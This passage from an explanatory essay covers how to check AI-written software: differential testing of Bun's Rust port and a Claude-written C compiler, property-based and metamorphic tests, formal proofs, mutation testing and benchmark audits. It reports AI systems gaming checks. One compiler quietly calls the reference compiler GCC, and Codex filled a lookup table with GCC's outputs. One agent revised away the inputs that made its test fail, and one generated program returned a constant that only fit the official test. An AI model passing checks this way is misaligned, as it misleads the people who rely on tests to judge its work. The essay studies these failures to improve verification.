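| Space for long file names | About 8.4 million names | 270,272 names, then a crash | A very large project |
| Colour codes in messages | Converted before the program inserted other text | Converted afterwards, which damaged the inserted text | A package name displayed as a link |

Running both versions on the inputs in the last column would have revealed each fault. A generator could easily have produced text with an odd number of bytes, but probably not a project with 270,000 long file names. Any comparison that used debugging builds would have missed the first fault, so a comparison should use the build that users will get.

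Nineteen faults is few for a program of this size, but it is not a final count. Sumner's post appeared six weeks before Bun 1.4, the first stable release in Rust, came out on 20 August (Bun, 2026). Some people had used the port before the stable release, including everyone who ran a version of Claude Code released after mid-June.

### When the reference is wrong

A reference can contain bugs, and a faithful port copies them. If the company's old bill-splitter were F2, a perfect translation would agree with it on every bill and still overcharge the last person. Bun's Zig code for file names had a mistake that put one entry past the end of a list. The agents copied it into Rust, where the lower limit on names meant that real projects could trigger it.

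Even a good test can depend on incidental behavior of the old version. One of Bun's tests gave the program a configuration file with 25,000 nested levels and required an error, because the old version would otherwise have run out of memory reserved for nested calls. The Rust version needed less of that memory and read the file successfully, so it failed the test, even though the test was meant to check that Bun didn't crash.

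Sometimes the disagreement shows that the port is better. Prisma, which runs customers' programs on Bun, reports a test of the same script on both versions. The Zig version was using more than 900 MiB of memory after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version peaked at about 118 MiB and stayed level for 4,096 rounds. Sumner's team counted 128 bugs in the last Zig release that the Rust version fixes.

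Anyone commissioning a port should therefore list the old program's known bugs and decide which ones the new program must keep. Keeping a bug can be right if other software depends on it. Carlini asked for a compiler compatible with GCC, so he may have wanted it to copy GCC even where GCC departs from the C standard.

Two implementations can also share a bug that nobody copied on purpose. Regehr notes that Codex's training data contains many C compilers, and Claude's surely does too. An agent that writes a new compiler may reproduce a mistake it learned from an old one, and comparing the two would not reveal it. A reference with a different origin is better, such as YARPGen, which works out the expected result while it writes the test program.

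### Disagreements without a bug

Some inputs have no correct answer. In C, for example, reading a variable before setting it is undefined behaviour. Two correct compilers can produce different results from a program that does this, so the difference isn't evidence of a bug in either one.

Shrinking a program can introduce this problem, since a reducer may delete the line that sets a variable if the compilers still disagree without it. Regehr once gave Codex a badly shrunken program. Codex tried to make the compiler match the reference and, in Regehr's words, went "badly wrong", but he noticed and discarded the change. An agent working alone might have kept it. Every shrunken case therefore needs a check that it is still valid before anyone changes code because of it. A bill on which every weight is zero needs the same check if nobody has decided what should happen.

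### Faults that never appear in the output

Two programs can give the same answers even if one is far slower. Code from Claude's compiler with all optimisations on runs more slowly than code from GCC with all optimisations off. Regehr suggests that the agents could have counted the instructions each compiled program executes and compared the counts with those for GCC without optimisation. He thinks Claude would have used this feedback to produce faster code, but calls that speculation.

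Memory use also needs a separate measurement, as Prisma's script shows, and security is even harder to check. According to wiggels-dev's *99.8% Test Coverage, 0.2% Undefined Behavior* (2026), the day after Bun's port was merged, someone reported that the new code failed basic checks with Miri, a tool that detects undefined behaviour in Rust. Random Chaos explains that one function could return a reference to memory that the program had already released. Often the old data is still there, so the output looks correct, but at other times the program can read something else or crash. Bun now runs Miri on a growing part of its code. Miri can't check whether a program uses encryption properly, and Regehr warns that random testing may also miss such errors.

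### Keeping the reference out of the agent's program

The easiest way for a program to match a reference implementation is to call it. If the new bill-splitter passes each bill to the old one without the company's knowledge, the two will agree on every input, and the company will discover the dependence when it switches the old program off. Claude's compiler calls GCC to produce the 16-bit code that Linux needs to start on x86 processors, because its own version came to more than 60 kilobytes and the limit was 32. Carlini discloses this and calls it cheating, but comparing results alone would not have revealed it.

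To prevent this, the tester can run the reference first, store its answers somewhere the new program can't read, and then run the new program on a machine without the reference. If the agent used the reference while it was working, as Codex did when it filled a lookup table with GCC's outputs, the test inputs must also be new, so the generator should produce them after the agent delivers its code.

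## Checking general rules when there is no reference implementation

Most new software has no older program to compare it with. A test can still detect many wrong answers by checking the output against a rule that every correct output must obey.

### Testing a rule on random inputs

A property-based test uses a generator to produce many inputs and an oracle to check a general rule on each one. Claessen and Hughes popularised the method in 2000 with QuickCheck, a Haskell tool, and many other languages now have similar libraries. When an input breaks the rule, the library shrinks it, as a reducer does in differential testing, and reports a small failing case.

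The rules should come from the requirement, as the three claims in the bill-splitter's specification do. An agent that took its rules from F1's code might write that every share is its exact proportion rounded to the nearest cent. F1 always satisfies that rule, but a correct program violates it whenever rounding loses or adds a cent.

The oracle can also contain mistakes. Computers store a number like 33⅓ only approximately, so a share exactly one cent from its proportion might fail by accident. Multiplying everything by the sum of the weights avoids fractions. For a total T, a share s, a weight w and a sum of weights W (all whole numbers), the rule that no share is more than one cent from its exact proportion becomes

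|s × W − T × w| ≤ W

When F2 splits 101 cents equally among three people, the last share is 35. The left side is |35 × 3 − 101 × 1| = 4, which is more than 3, so the test fails.

With three equal weights and random totals, the rules catch different faults:

| Rule | F1 (rounds each share) | F2 (gives the last person the remainder) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cents | Never fails | Never fails |
| Shares add up to the total | Fails on two thirds of totals | Never fails |
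| No share more than one cent from its exact proportion | Never fails | Fails on one third of totals |

Dividing a total by three leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 cents. F1 loses a cent when 1 is left and adds one when 2 are left. When 1 is left, F2 overcharges the last person by ⅔ of a cent, which the specification allows. When 2 are left, it overcharges them by 1⅓ cents, which violates the specification. If the three remainders are equally likely, each random total has a one-in-three chance of exposing F2. The probability that ten random totals all miss F2 is (2/3)^10, or 1.7%, and for twenty it is 0.03%. A test that checked only whether the shares add up to the total would never expose F2.

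The choice of inputs matters as much as their number. F2 splits every two-person bill correctly, so tests that use only such bills never expose its error. For three or more people with equal weights, F2 fails on (n − 2)/n of totals, where n is the number of people. That is 80% for ten people and 95% for forty.

*AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, by Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, notes that a program that fails on a fraction ε of random inputs passes k independent tests with probability (1 − ε)^k. A bug that affects one input in 10,000 therefore goes undetected in 1,000 tests about 90% of the time. One of the paper's examples is a binary search bug in Java's standard library that appeared only on very large inputs and went unnoticed for nearly a decade.

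The specification must also allow the inputs or explicitly require the program to reject them. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026), Liang, Gan and colleagues had two small models write tests for programming contests and ran the inputs on several accepted solutions. Two doctoral students then examined 300 inputs on which those solutions had crashed or disagreed, and both judged about 94% invalid under the problem statement (a weighted estimate).

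The same study shows the advantage of rules that need no expected answer. On a separate set of tasks, the expected answers that the models wrote matched the accepted solutions only 28% and 50% of the time, even where those solutions all agreed. Larger models would probably do better.

### Relating one output to another

A metamorphic relation is a rule that links a program's outputs for two related inputs. For example, sin(π − x) must equal sin(x), and a test can check this without knowing the correct value of either. Chen and colleagues introduced the idea in 1998.

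For the bill-splitter, a good relation is that multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the split. This follows from the words "in proportion", because weights of 1 and 2 give the same proportions as weights of 1,000,000 and 2,000,000. F1 and F2 both satisfy the relation, so it doesn't expose either of them. It would expose a program that multiplies the total by each weight in 32-bit integers, because 10,000 cents times 1,000,000 is too large to fit.

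The specification doesn't strictly guarantee even this relation, because it leaves open who gets a spare cent. A program that picked that person at random would meet the specification but violate the relation. Before using the test, someone should ask whether the same proportions must always produce the same shares.

Another relation is false, although it sounds just as reasonable: reordering the people in the list must not change what each person pays. Suppose a correct program gives any spare cent to the first person. When Ana, Ben and Carla split 100 cents equally, Ana pays 34. If the list is reversed, Carla pays 34 and Ana pays 33. A test of this relation would reject the program, although both splits are correct.

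A weaker relation is that reordering the list never changes anyone's share by more than one cent. This holds if the third claim in the specification is worded "less than one cent", because each share must then be the exact proportion rounded up or down, and those two values are at most a cent apart. The correct program satisfies this relation, but F2 still violates it. When three people split 101 cents, F2 charges Carla 35 cents if she is last in the list and 33 if she is first.

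Metamorphic relations are most useful when there is no single correct output. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) includes programs that run language models for many users at once. Nobody can say in advance what a model should answer, but a user's answer should not depend on which other requests the program is handling. An agent turned this rule into a test that sends the same request alongside different sets of other requests and compares the answers.

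### Testing sequences of operations

The rules so far apply to programs whose answer depends only on the current input. A payment service has state, meaning its behaviour also depends on earlier requests. The rule for the service in Sion and April's experiment is that retrying a payment with the same key must never create a second transaction.

A test of this rule generates sequences of operations, such as logging in, paying and retrying, and runs them on the service. It also keeps a simple record of what should have happened, which here is a list of each combination of user and key used to make a payment. After every step, the number of transactions must equal the number of entries in the list. When a sequence fails, the library removes steps as long as the sequence still fails.

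One of Sion and April's seeded faults tied the key to the login session. The shortest sequence that exposes it is to log in, pay, log in again and repeat the payment with the same key. A test that retries within one session misses it. Suppose that after the first login, each step is equally likely to be a payment with that key or a new login. A sequence of three steps exposes the fault one time in eight, and a sequence of ten steps about 95% of the time. The generator should draw keys from a small pool, because if it creates a new key for every payment, no sequence contains a retry and the fault is never exposed.

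The test's record must also follow the requirement. If an agent copies the service's bookkeeping and stores each key under its session, the test will count the second charge as correct. Counting transactions is also better than checking only that retries add no transactions, because a service that never charged anyone would pass that check. If two users use the same key, the count reveals whether the service lets one user's payment block the other's.

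A test that only sends successful requests one after another will miss some faults. Amrollahi and colleagues mention errors that appear only when operations overlap, and records left inconsistent when a machine crashes between two writes. For payments, the test should include a retry that arrives while the first request is still running and a connection that fails after the charge but before the reply. The specification should define what happens if a retry has the same key but a different amount.

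The test must also be able to detect whether the rule holds. Naziri and colleagues describe this problem in cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule. Its manual explains which lines of a file are settings and which are jobs, but the program doesn't report how it read a line. An agent solved this by using cronie's limit of 1,000 settings. The agent's test put 1,000 settings before the line in question, so cronie would report an error only if it read that line as another setting.

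### How well agents write rules

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 test 100 Python packages. They told it to check only rules that the documentation, comments or calling code supported, and to review each failure before reporting a bug. It produced 984 reports at an average cost of $5.56 each.

Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports and judged 28 valid (56%), but only 16 worth sending to the developers. They had drawn the sample from the 80% of reports that the model rated highest, so the valid share of all 984 may be lower. Of the 21 reports with a perfect score on a later rating, 18 were valid.

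One valid report concerned a function in NumPy, a widely used numerical library. The function draws random numbers from a distribution with no negative values, but it sometimes returned negative ones, and the developers accepted a fix. Some false alarms came from rules that the agent had inferred from a name. One class in a web library was called a dictionary and built on Python's dictionary type, so the agent tested whether it behaved like one. A maintainer had already explained that it was not meant to.

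Naziri and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 with a slightly modified version of the same agent instructions on ten large programs, including the PostgreSQL database and the GCC compiler. They examined 30 distinct test failures and judged only nine to be real bugs (30%, 95% confidence interval 17% to 48%).

In a separate search for bugs, another agent discarded the failures it judged to be false alarms, and the researchers read and reproduced each remaining candidate they chose to report. They filed 180 reports, of which developers confirmed 109, rejected three and had not decided on 68. Others had already reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, so 65 were new. The low number of rejections shows that the filtering was useful, but not that most raw failures were bugs. Only 24 of the reports concerned crashes or similar failures. The rest concerned wrong results, which a test can detect only if it has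 a rule for the output.

The rule came from documentation in 78% of the agent's tests and from code in 14%. For programs that serve language models, the share from code was 38%. Language models assigned these labels, so the percentages are approximate. A rule taken from code can still expose an inconsistency between two functions, but not a misreading that both share.

Agents can also make a good test worse when they revise it. In one session, the agent reported a failure in a PyTorch function, but its final test no longer generated the inputs that caused the failure. Anyone using such tests should keep the failing inputs and ask for a reason whenever the agent excludes inputs.

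Both studies tested software that people had already used for years. Neither measured how many bugs these tests would find in code an agent had just written.

### From random inputs to proof

Random testing can miss a fault that needs a very specific input. Symbolic execution treats the inputs as unknowns and uses a solver to look for values that break the rule. In *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026), an agent wrote the rules, as well as the stand-ins that symbolic execution needs for databases and other parts of a program's environment. The tool found 221 reproducible bugs in eleven web applications. When asked to look for bugs directly, the same model found 1,824 but missed a third of the 221, mostly bugs that needed unusual inputs.

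A proof covers every input. For example, a bill-splitter might round each exact share down to a whole cent, then give one spare cent each to people whose exact share includes a fraction of a cent. The fractions it cuts off add up to the number of spare cents. Since each fraction is less than one cent, there are always enough of these people to receive the spare cents. The shares therefore add up to the bill, and each is less than one cent from its exact proportion. This holds for every bill with a total of zero or more, no negative weights and at least one positive weight. Tools such as Lean and Dafny can check this kind of argument mechanically against the program itself.

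But a proof covers only the rule being proved. F2's shares add up to the total on every bill, and a proof of this would be valid even though F2 overcharges the last person.

Amrollahi and colleagues argue that coding benchmarks should require proofs, because no finite set of tests can establish a claim about infinitely many inputs. They had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, both since superseded, write small functions in Lean. If a function passed its tests, the model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and then up to 50 to prove it wrong.

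| Benchmark and model | Tasks | Programs that passed the tests | Proved correct | Proved wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verina, Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 142 | 29 | 0 |
| Verina, GPT-5.1 | 189 | 136 | 35 | 0 |
| VeriBench, Claude Opus 4.6 | 153 | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| VeriBench, GPT-5.1 | 153 | 44 | 1 | 0 |

The researchers accept that most of the unproved programs are probably correct. Their results therefore show how hard it was for these models to write proofs, but give little evidence of how often incorrect programs pass tests.

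They also took six real bugs that the test suites of Python projects had missed, and for each wrote a rule in Lean that the corrected code obeyed and the faulty code broke. These are better examples of what tests can miss. But the researchers chose them from about twenty attempts and wrote the rules from bug reports, so the examples don't show that someone writing a specification beforehand would have included the right rule.

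### Proofs of weak or empty specifications

One of the six bugs was in SymPy, a mathematics library. The affected function is meant to list the rearrangements of a sequence that move every element, but the faulty version also returned some that left elements in place. Amrollahi and colleagues' rule requires every rearrangement the function returns to move every element. They wrote the rule that way on purpose to isolate the bug, but it would be too weak as a full specification, because a function that returned no rearrangements would satisfy it.

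A specification is weak if it permits some wrong programs and vacuous if it permits any program. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) illustrates weakness with a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result be at least zero, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 can still pass verification.

They also reproduced another group's method, in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a tool translates it into Python. With Claude Opus 4.7, Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 programs for simple tasks. But 94.7% of the accepted programs didn't state what the result should be, so Dafny had checked only other things, such as whether the program finishes. The example in the prompt didn't state the expected result either, which probably explains much of this.

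Vempaty and colleagues' own system required every specification to refer to a separately written rule, but 11.5% of the fully verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may come from the translation or from faulty tests. On the second benchmark, 1,316 verified programs passed the hidden tests, but only 535 also passed a further set of checks, one of which tried the specification on correct and incorrect outputs.

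A model that sees wrong code may also write a specification to match it. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 903 wrong C programs and their requirements, without saying that the code was wrong. Each model wrote a specification that matched the requirement for only about a quarter of the programs. The study's automatic sorting left many of GPT-5.5's specifications unclassified, so that model's true share may be higher.

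Together, the three models produced 1,730 specifications with valid syntax, and 185 of them (11%) led the verifier to accept a wrong program. The study classed 111 of these as following the program's mistake and 74 as merely too weak. A specification for F1 that requires each share to be rounded separately would belong to the first group.

A proof that a program meets its specification is weak evidence that the specification is right. On 500 correct programs, the models' specifications passed verification 22.7% of the time when they were written from the code alone, and 18.5% when the models also saw the requirement. In one case, the requirement described a shape step by step, while the program used a short formula. When the model saw only the code, it copied the formula into the specification, and the verifier accepted it at once. When the model also saw the requirement, it specified the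 steps instead, and the verifier could not prove that they led to the formula.

Looking for empty specifications catches only the most obviously weak ones. *Re:Form* (2025) examined 115 failures by a model that wrote Dafny specifications and found 60 weak specifications but only four trivial ones. A better check is to try the specification on wrong answers. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) adds tests that the verifier should reject and has the model try again if the verifier accepts one.

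Someone who can't read Lean or Dafny can still help check a specification by supplying wrong answers that it should reject. For the bill-splitter, it should reject splitting 100 cents into 33, 33 and 33, which leaves out a cent, and splitting 101 cents into 33, 33 and 35, which is less even than 34, 34 and 33.

### Testing a verified compiler

A proof can also fail to protect users if it makes wrong assumptions about what lies outside the proven code. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) tested Axon, a compiler for a small language that Claude wrote in Lean under human supervision. Axon's proofs cover the translation from an internal form of the program to an internal form of the machine's instructions. They don't cover the parser that reads the program's text, the printer that writes out the instructions, or the accuracy of the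 model of what each instruction does.

The first test ran 8,200 random sequences of instructions both in the model and on a real processor. The results differed or the test failed to run in 82% of cases. Five defects caused these failures, three in the printer, one in the model and one in both. For example, the model put negative decimal numbers in the wrong order. A proof based on that model could be valid while the compiled program gave the wrong answer on a real machine.

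Another test checked that printing a program as text and reading it back returned the same program. All 13.8 million programs in the first half-hour failed, because the printer declared each variable on its own line and the parser expected a single declaration. Fixing this revealed three more defects. After Claude Opus 4.8 repaired the defects that the two tests had exposed, 4,600 new instruction sequences and 18 million new programs produced no failures.

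Random programs exposed an optimisation that could overwrite a value that was still needed by storing another in the same place. Axon's optimisations are not themselves proved correct, but each must supply evidence that it preserved the program's meaning, and a proved checker examines that evidence. The checker rejected the faulty optimisation, so the optimisation could not produce wrong code. The checker was also too strict, and eight of the 14 repairs in this part of the compiler made it accept valid evidence that it had been rejecting. Those rejections could make compiled programs slower but not incorrect.

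The test of printing and reading back would pass even if the printer and parser shared a mistake. It also generates only valid programs, so, like the tests used to develop Claude's C Compiler, it can't show whether the parser rejects invalid ones.

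## Testing the check on wrong and on differently correct programs

A check is also a program, and a bug can make it pass everything. Suppose a property-based test for the bill-splitter has a faulty generator that produces no bills. The loop that applies the rules never runs, and the testing tool reports success, just as it would after a thousand correct splits. Before relying on a pass, people should therefore confirm that the check rejects some wrong programs. They should also confirm that it accepts correct programs that make different choices from the one the check's author had in mind, because a check that rejected everything would also reject every wrong program.

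### Starting with the code before the change

The nearest wrong program is often the code before the agent changed it. If the agent had to repair the bill-splitter F2, the new test should fail on F2 and pass on the repaired version. A test that passes on both gives no evidence about the repair, although it may still help check that other features work.

The cause of the failure matters. If the bill-splitter is new, every test fails at first because the function it calls doesn't exist. It is better to start with a stub, here a function with the right name that always returns zeros. The first visible test should then fail with a message that it expected 50 and 50 but got 0 and 0. A message about a missing file or a misspelt name means the test never reached the comparison.

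Almost any test rejects a stub, so rejecting one is weak evidence that a check works. F3, a slightly less obvious wrong program, memorises the answers to the two visible tests and returns zeros for every other bill. The visible tests reject the stub but accept F3, as they accept F1 and F2.

### Small changes to a correct program

Mutation analysis produces subtler wrong programs automatically. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a deleted line or a "greater than" turned into "greater than or equal to". The tool runs the tests on each mutant, and the tests "kill" it if at least one test fails.

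Some changes make no difference to what the program does. The result is an equivalent mutant, which behaves like the original on every input, so no correct test can kill it. The mutation score leaves these out:

mutation score = mutants killed ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

The example program is a correct bill-splitter. It rounds every exact share down, counts the spare cents, then goes through the list from the top and gives one cent to each person whose share lost a fraction, as long as the number of spare cents is above zero. The table shows five mutants of this program and three sets of tests. The exact-answer test requires 100 cents split among three people to give 34, 33 and 33, in that order. The test of the two rules uses 20 random totals with three equal weights and checks that the shares add up to the total and that no share is more than one cent from its exact proportion.

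| Change to the program | Visible tests only | With the exact-answer test | With the two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the weights | Killed | Killed | Killed |
| Rounds up instead of down | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| Stops when one spare cent is left | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| Tests for "not zero" instead of "above zero" (equivalent) | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Starts from the bottom of the list | Survives | Killed | Survives |
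| Mutation score | 1/4 | 4/4 | 3/4 |

The exact-answer test scores highest only because it kills the last mutant, which splits 100 cents into 33, 33 and 34 and meets the specification. Mutation tools can't distinguish a wrong program from one that is correct in a different way, so tests that are too strict score higher. Before writing a test to kill a surviving mutant, someone should ask which claim in the specification the mutant violates, if any.

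### Do mutants resemble real faults?

Two hypotheses that DeMillo and colleagues put forward in 1978 support the use of mutants. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers usually write nearly correct code. The coupling hypothesis is that tests which detect small, simple faults also detect most complicated ones.

The evidence that mutants are coupled to real faults is fairly good. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) summarises several studies, which found that tests that detect more mutants also tend to detect more real faults. But about 27% of the real faults were not coupled to commonly generated mutants, so a suite could kill all those mutants and still miss these faults. Real faults also tend to involve more code than a mutant's single edit.

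People can instead plant faults by hand, choosing mistakes that a programmer might make, as Sion and April did with their 46. These faults can be too hard to detect. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) cites a comparison of mutants, real faults and hand-planted faults, in which the hand-planted faults could make a test suite look weaker than it was. A detection rate on planted faults is therefore most useful for comparing two checks on the same faults.

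Most of this evidence comes from code that people wrote, so it's unclear how well it applies to agents, whose wrong programs can differ from correct ones by much more than a small edit. F3, for example, contains no division.

### Mutants at Meta

Meta uses mutants to decide which generated tests to keep. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, a tool that starts from a written concern, such as a past privacy bug. A language model creates mutants by planting similar faults in existing code. If a mutant compiles and passes all the current tests, the model writes a new test that must pass on the original code and fail on the mutant.

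In late 2024, the company ran ACH on 10,795 classes from its Android apps. The tool generated 9,095 mutants that the existing tests missed, classified 4,660 of them as not equivalent to the original code, and wrote 571 tests that each killed a mutant. Nearly half of these tests (277) ran only lines that the existing tests already ran, so a tool that looked only for untested lines would have discarded them. Engineers on WhatsApp and Messenger accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed, though they considered only 36% relevant to privacy.

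A quarter of the mutants were trivially equivalent to the original. On its own, the model that looked for equivalent mutants found only 47% of them, and 79% of those it flagged were equivalent. Simple preprocessing raised these figures to 96% and 95%. The model's errors do little harm here because the tool delivers a test only if it kills its mutant, as *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) explains. An equivalent mutant therefore wastes computing time but never leads to a bad test.

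ACH is meant to catch future mistakes. It treats the current code as correct, so it can keep tests that enforce an existing bug.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that looks for bugs in a change before it goes live. A model reads the proposed change and its summary, infers what the engineer intended, and lists ways the attempt could go wrong. It turns each risk into a mutant of the old code and writes a test that passes on the old code but fails on the mutant. The system then runs these tests on the proposed change. A failure may mean that the engineer made one of the predicted mistakes or a related one.

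This procedure produced at least one such failure for 7.9% of changes, compared with 1.6% when the model wrote tests to kill mutants of the old code without the change as input. Information about the purpose of a change evidently helps in predicting how the code might be wrong.

Most failures were still false alarms. A test that passes on the old code will also fail on the new code if the engineer changed the code's behaviour on purpose. Meta used fixed rules and language models to filter the failures, then asked engineers about 41 of them. The engineers confirmed eight bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures in live systems. Dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes. Meta had picked changes that it considered risky, so ordinary changes would probably yield fewer bugs for the same effort.

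### Past bugs and other agents' failed attempts

A project's history provides real wrong programs for testing a check. For each past bug, the repository holds the faulty version and the repaired one, and a good check should fail on the first and pass on the second. Old bugs are especially useful for a port or a rewrite, where an agent may make the same mistakes as the original programmers. The history is less useful for new features, because it contains no past bugs in them.

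Failed attempts by other agents fill this gap. *OmniCode*, a benchmark by Sonwane, Tu and colleagues (2026), uses them to grade tests. The researchers had several small models try to fix real bugs and collected attempts that were relevant but wrong, aiming for three per bug. For Python, they also had a model insert a common kind of bug into the correct fix. The agent being evaluated receives the bug report and writes tests, which succeed only if they pass on the developers' fix and fail on every wrong one.

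Among five models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, the best result in any of three programming languages was 25%, by DeepSeek-V3.1 on C++. The models are no longer the newest. The score also combines two kinds of failure, tests that accept a wrong fix and tests that reject the right one.

Anyone commissioning software can copy this method on a small scale by giving the same request to a few cheap models, finding the attempts that are clearly wrong, and running the check on them. If the check accepts one of these attempts, it has missed a mistake an agent actually made.

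*OmniCode* uses only one correct program per task, the developers' own fix. A test that checks for an incidental detail of that fix, such as the exact wording of an error message, would look excellent because the fix would pass it and the wrong attempts would fail it.

### Counting both kinds of rejection

Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Generation*, propose a way to expose such tests. They recommend collecting several faulty programs and several correct ones that differ in permitted ways, then reporting two numbers for a set of tests T:

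DetectFault(T) = faulty programs that T rejects ÷ all faulty programs in the pool

RejectLegal(T) = correct programs that T rejects ÷ all correct programs in the pool

A good check has a high DetectFault and a RejectLegal of zero. Both measures depend on trustworthy labels for the programs. The survey recommends these measures but reports no results from using them.

For the bill-splitter, the faulty pool is F1, F2 and F3. The three correct programs all round the exact shares down and give one spare cent each to people whose share lost a fraction, but they hand out the cents in different orders. One starts from the beginning of the list, another starts from the end, and the third starts with whoever lost the largest fraction and breaks ties in list order.

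| Check | Faulty programs rejected | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tests only | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| Visible tests, and 100 cents with weights 1 and 2 must give 33 and 67 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Visible tests, and 100 cents among three must give 34, 33 and 33 | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| Visible tests, and the shares add up on 20 random totals | 2/3 | 0/3 |
| Visible tests, and both rules on 20 random totals | 3/3 (almost surely) | 0/3 |

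The test that requires 33 and 67, the exact shares rounded to the nearest cent, rejects only one faulty program, F3, and passes F1 and F2. It also rejects the correct program that favors the first person, which returns 34 and 66.

The test that expects 34, 33 and 33 rejects all three faulty programs, but it rejects F2 for returning 33, 33 and 34, which is a correct split. An agent that sees this failure could pass the test by giving the whole remainder to the first person instead of the last. The new program would pass every test in that row of the table but would still charge the first person 35 cents when three people split 101 cents.

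In the last row, F3 fails whenever the total is above zero, and 20 random totals almost always expose F1 and F2 too. A correct program follows the rules for any total the generator produces.

A perfect score still depends on which wrong programs are in the pool. A fourth one, F4, might handle two people correctly but ignore the weights when there are more. It would pass the visible tests, which involve only two people, and it would pass both rules on every random total, because the generator always uses three equal weights. Adding F4 to the pool would lower the score from 3/3 to 3/4. The generator should therefore vary the weights and the number of people, a need that testing only F1, F2 and F3 would not have shown.

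For this reason, Liang and colleagues recommend testing a check with faults that its author did not use when writing it. An author who keeps revising a check until it rejects every program in the pool can overfit it to those programs, much as an agent can overfit its code to visible tests. Holding back a few faulty programs until the check is finished gives a fairer result.

The list of points that the specification leaves open is a good source of correct programs, because someone can write or request one program for each permitted choice on each point. If the specification allows any order of spare cents, for instance, two programs with opposite orders will expose most tests that depend on a particular order. Cuadron and Gupta ran each generated suite on only one correct program, so some of the suites that accepted it might have rejected other correct programs.

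### Looking for faults in programs that already passed

A pool of wrong programs can also be drawn from programs believed to be correct. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents examine 4,487 attempts at programming tasks from five benchmarks. Every attempt had passed its benchmark's official tests, and most came from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

For each attempt, an agent running GPT-5.5 prepares three copies of the project: one unchanged, one with the reference solution and one with the attempt. The unchanged copy shows which official tests pass without any work. The agent splits the request into small requirements, looks for any that the attempt may violate, and writes a test for each suspected violation. It keeps a test only if the reference solution passes and the attempt fails.

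A test that agrees with the reference may still enforce choices that nobody asked for. A second agent therefore checks each test against the request alone and rejects any test that demands more than the request does. An attempt counts as refuted if at least one test remains after this review.

| Benchmark | Attempts that passed | Refuted | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) | 45.7% → 25.8% |
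| SkillsBench (13 tasks) | 55 | 10 (18.2%) | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon (2 tasks) | 28 | 15 (53.6%) | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (7.6%) | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 (29.2%) | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| Total | 4,487 | 1,545 (34.4%) | 50.6% → 33.2% |

DeepSWE supplied 80% of the refuted attempts, so the total mostly reflects that benchmark. It has only 113 tasks, with about 25 passing attempts each, so one missing test can add many refuted attempts to the total. On the other four benchmarks together, TestJack refuted 18.6% of passing attempts. The corrected success rates may also be too low, because Yao and colleagues re-examined only the attempts that had passed. Some of the 4,375 failed attempts may have been correct programs rejected by an overly strict test.

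One task was to make Navidrome, a music server, store the paths of all the image files for each album. The official evaluation's only test checked that the program noticed a file called cover.jpg while scanning a folder. GPT-5.6 wrote the scanning code but never created the database column for the paths, so the server couldn't store them. TestJack's test ran the application's own database setup and looked for the column. Some of the project's existing tests failed with the message "no such column", but the benchmark didn't run them.

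In another case, the book catalogue Open Library needed code to move readers' notes from one record to another and report how many moves failed because of conflicts. The official test contained exactly one conflict. GPT-5.6 wrote code that always returned 1 and cancelled the whole move if any note conflicted. Tests with two conflicts, or with one conflict and one note that could be moved, exposed both faults. The request mentioned "one failure" in an example, and Yao and colleagues do not claim that the model meant to cheat.

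Tests written in advance found far fewer of these faults. SWE-ABS, an earlier tool, strengthens a benchmark's tests before anyone submits a solution, partly by adding tests that kill mutants of the reference solution. On three of the benchmarks, its tests rejected only 9.9% of the attempts that TestJack's full audit had refuted. The comparison favours TestJack because it treats TestJack's verdicts as correct, but it still suggests that mutants of a correct solution are a poor substitute for the mistakes agents make on large tasks, and that a check's author should look at some real attempts before considering the check finished.

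### When every attempt fails the new test

A full audit of each attempt is expensive, so Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper version that writes some tests for each task in advance, audits up to three attempts in depth, and runs all the resulting tests on the others. It cost 15% as much and found 72% of the attempts that the full audit had rejected. But it rejected 1,863 attempts, compared with 1,265 for the full audit, and only 49% of the attempts it rejected were also rejected by the full audit.

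Many of the disagreements came from tests that enforced one reading of an unclear request. One task required a text display to have a flag, is_following_end, for whether it was following the newest entries. The request didn't specify the flag's value when automatic scrolling is off. In the reference solution it is false, and a new test required that. All 30 attempts set it to true, because the display was at the end, and all 30 failed. RejectLegal would have been zero for this test if measured on the reference solution alone.

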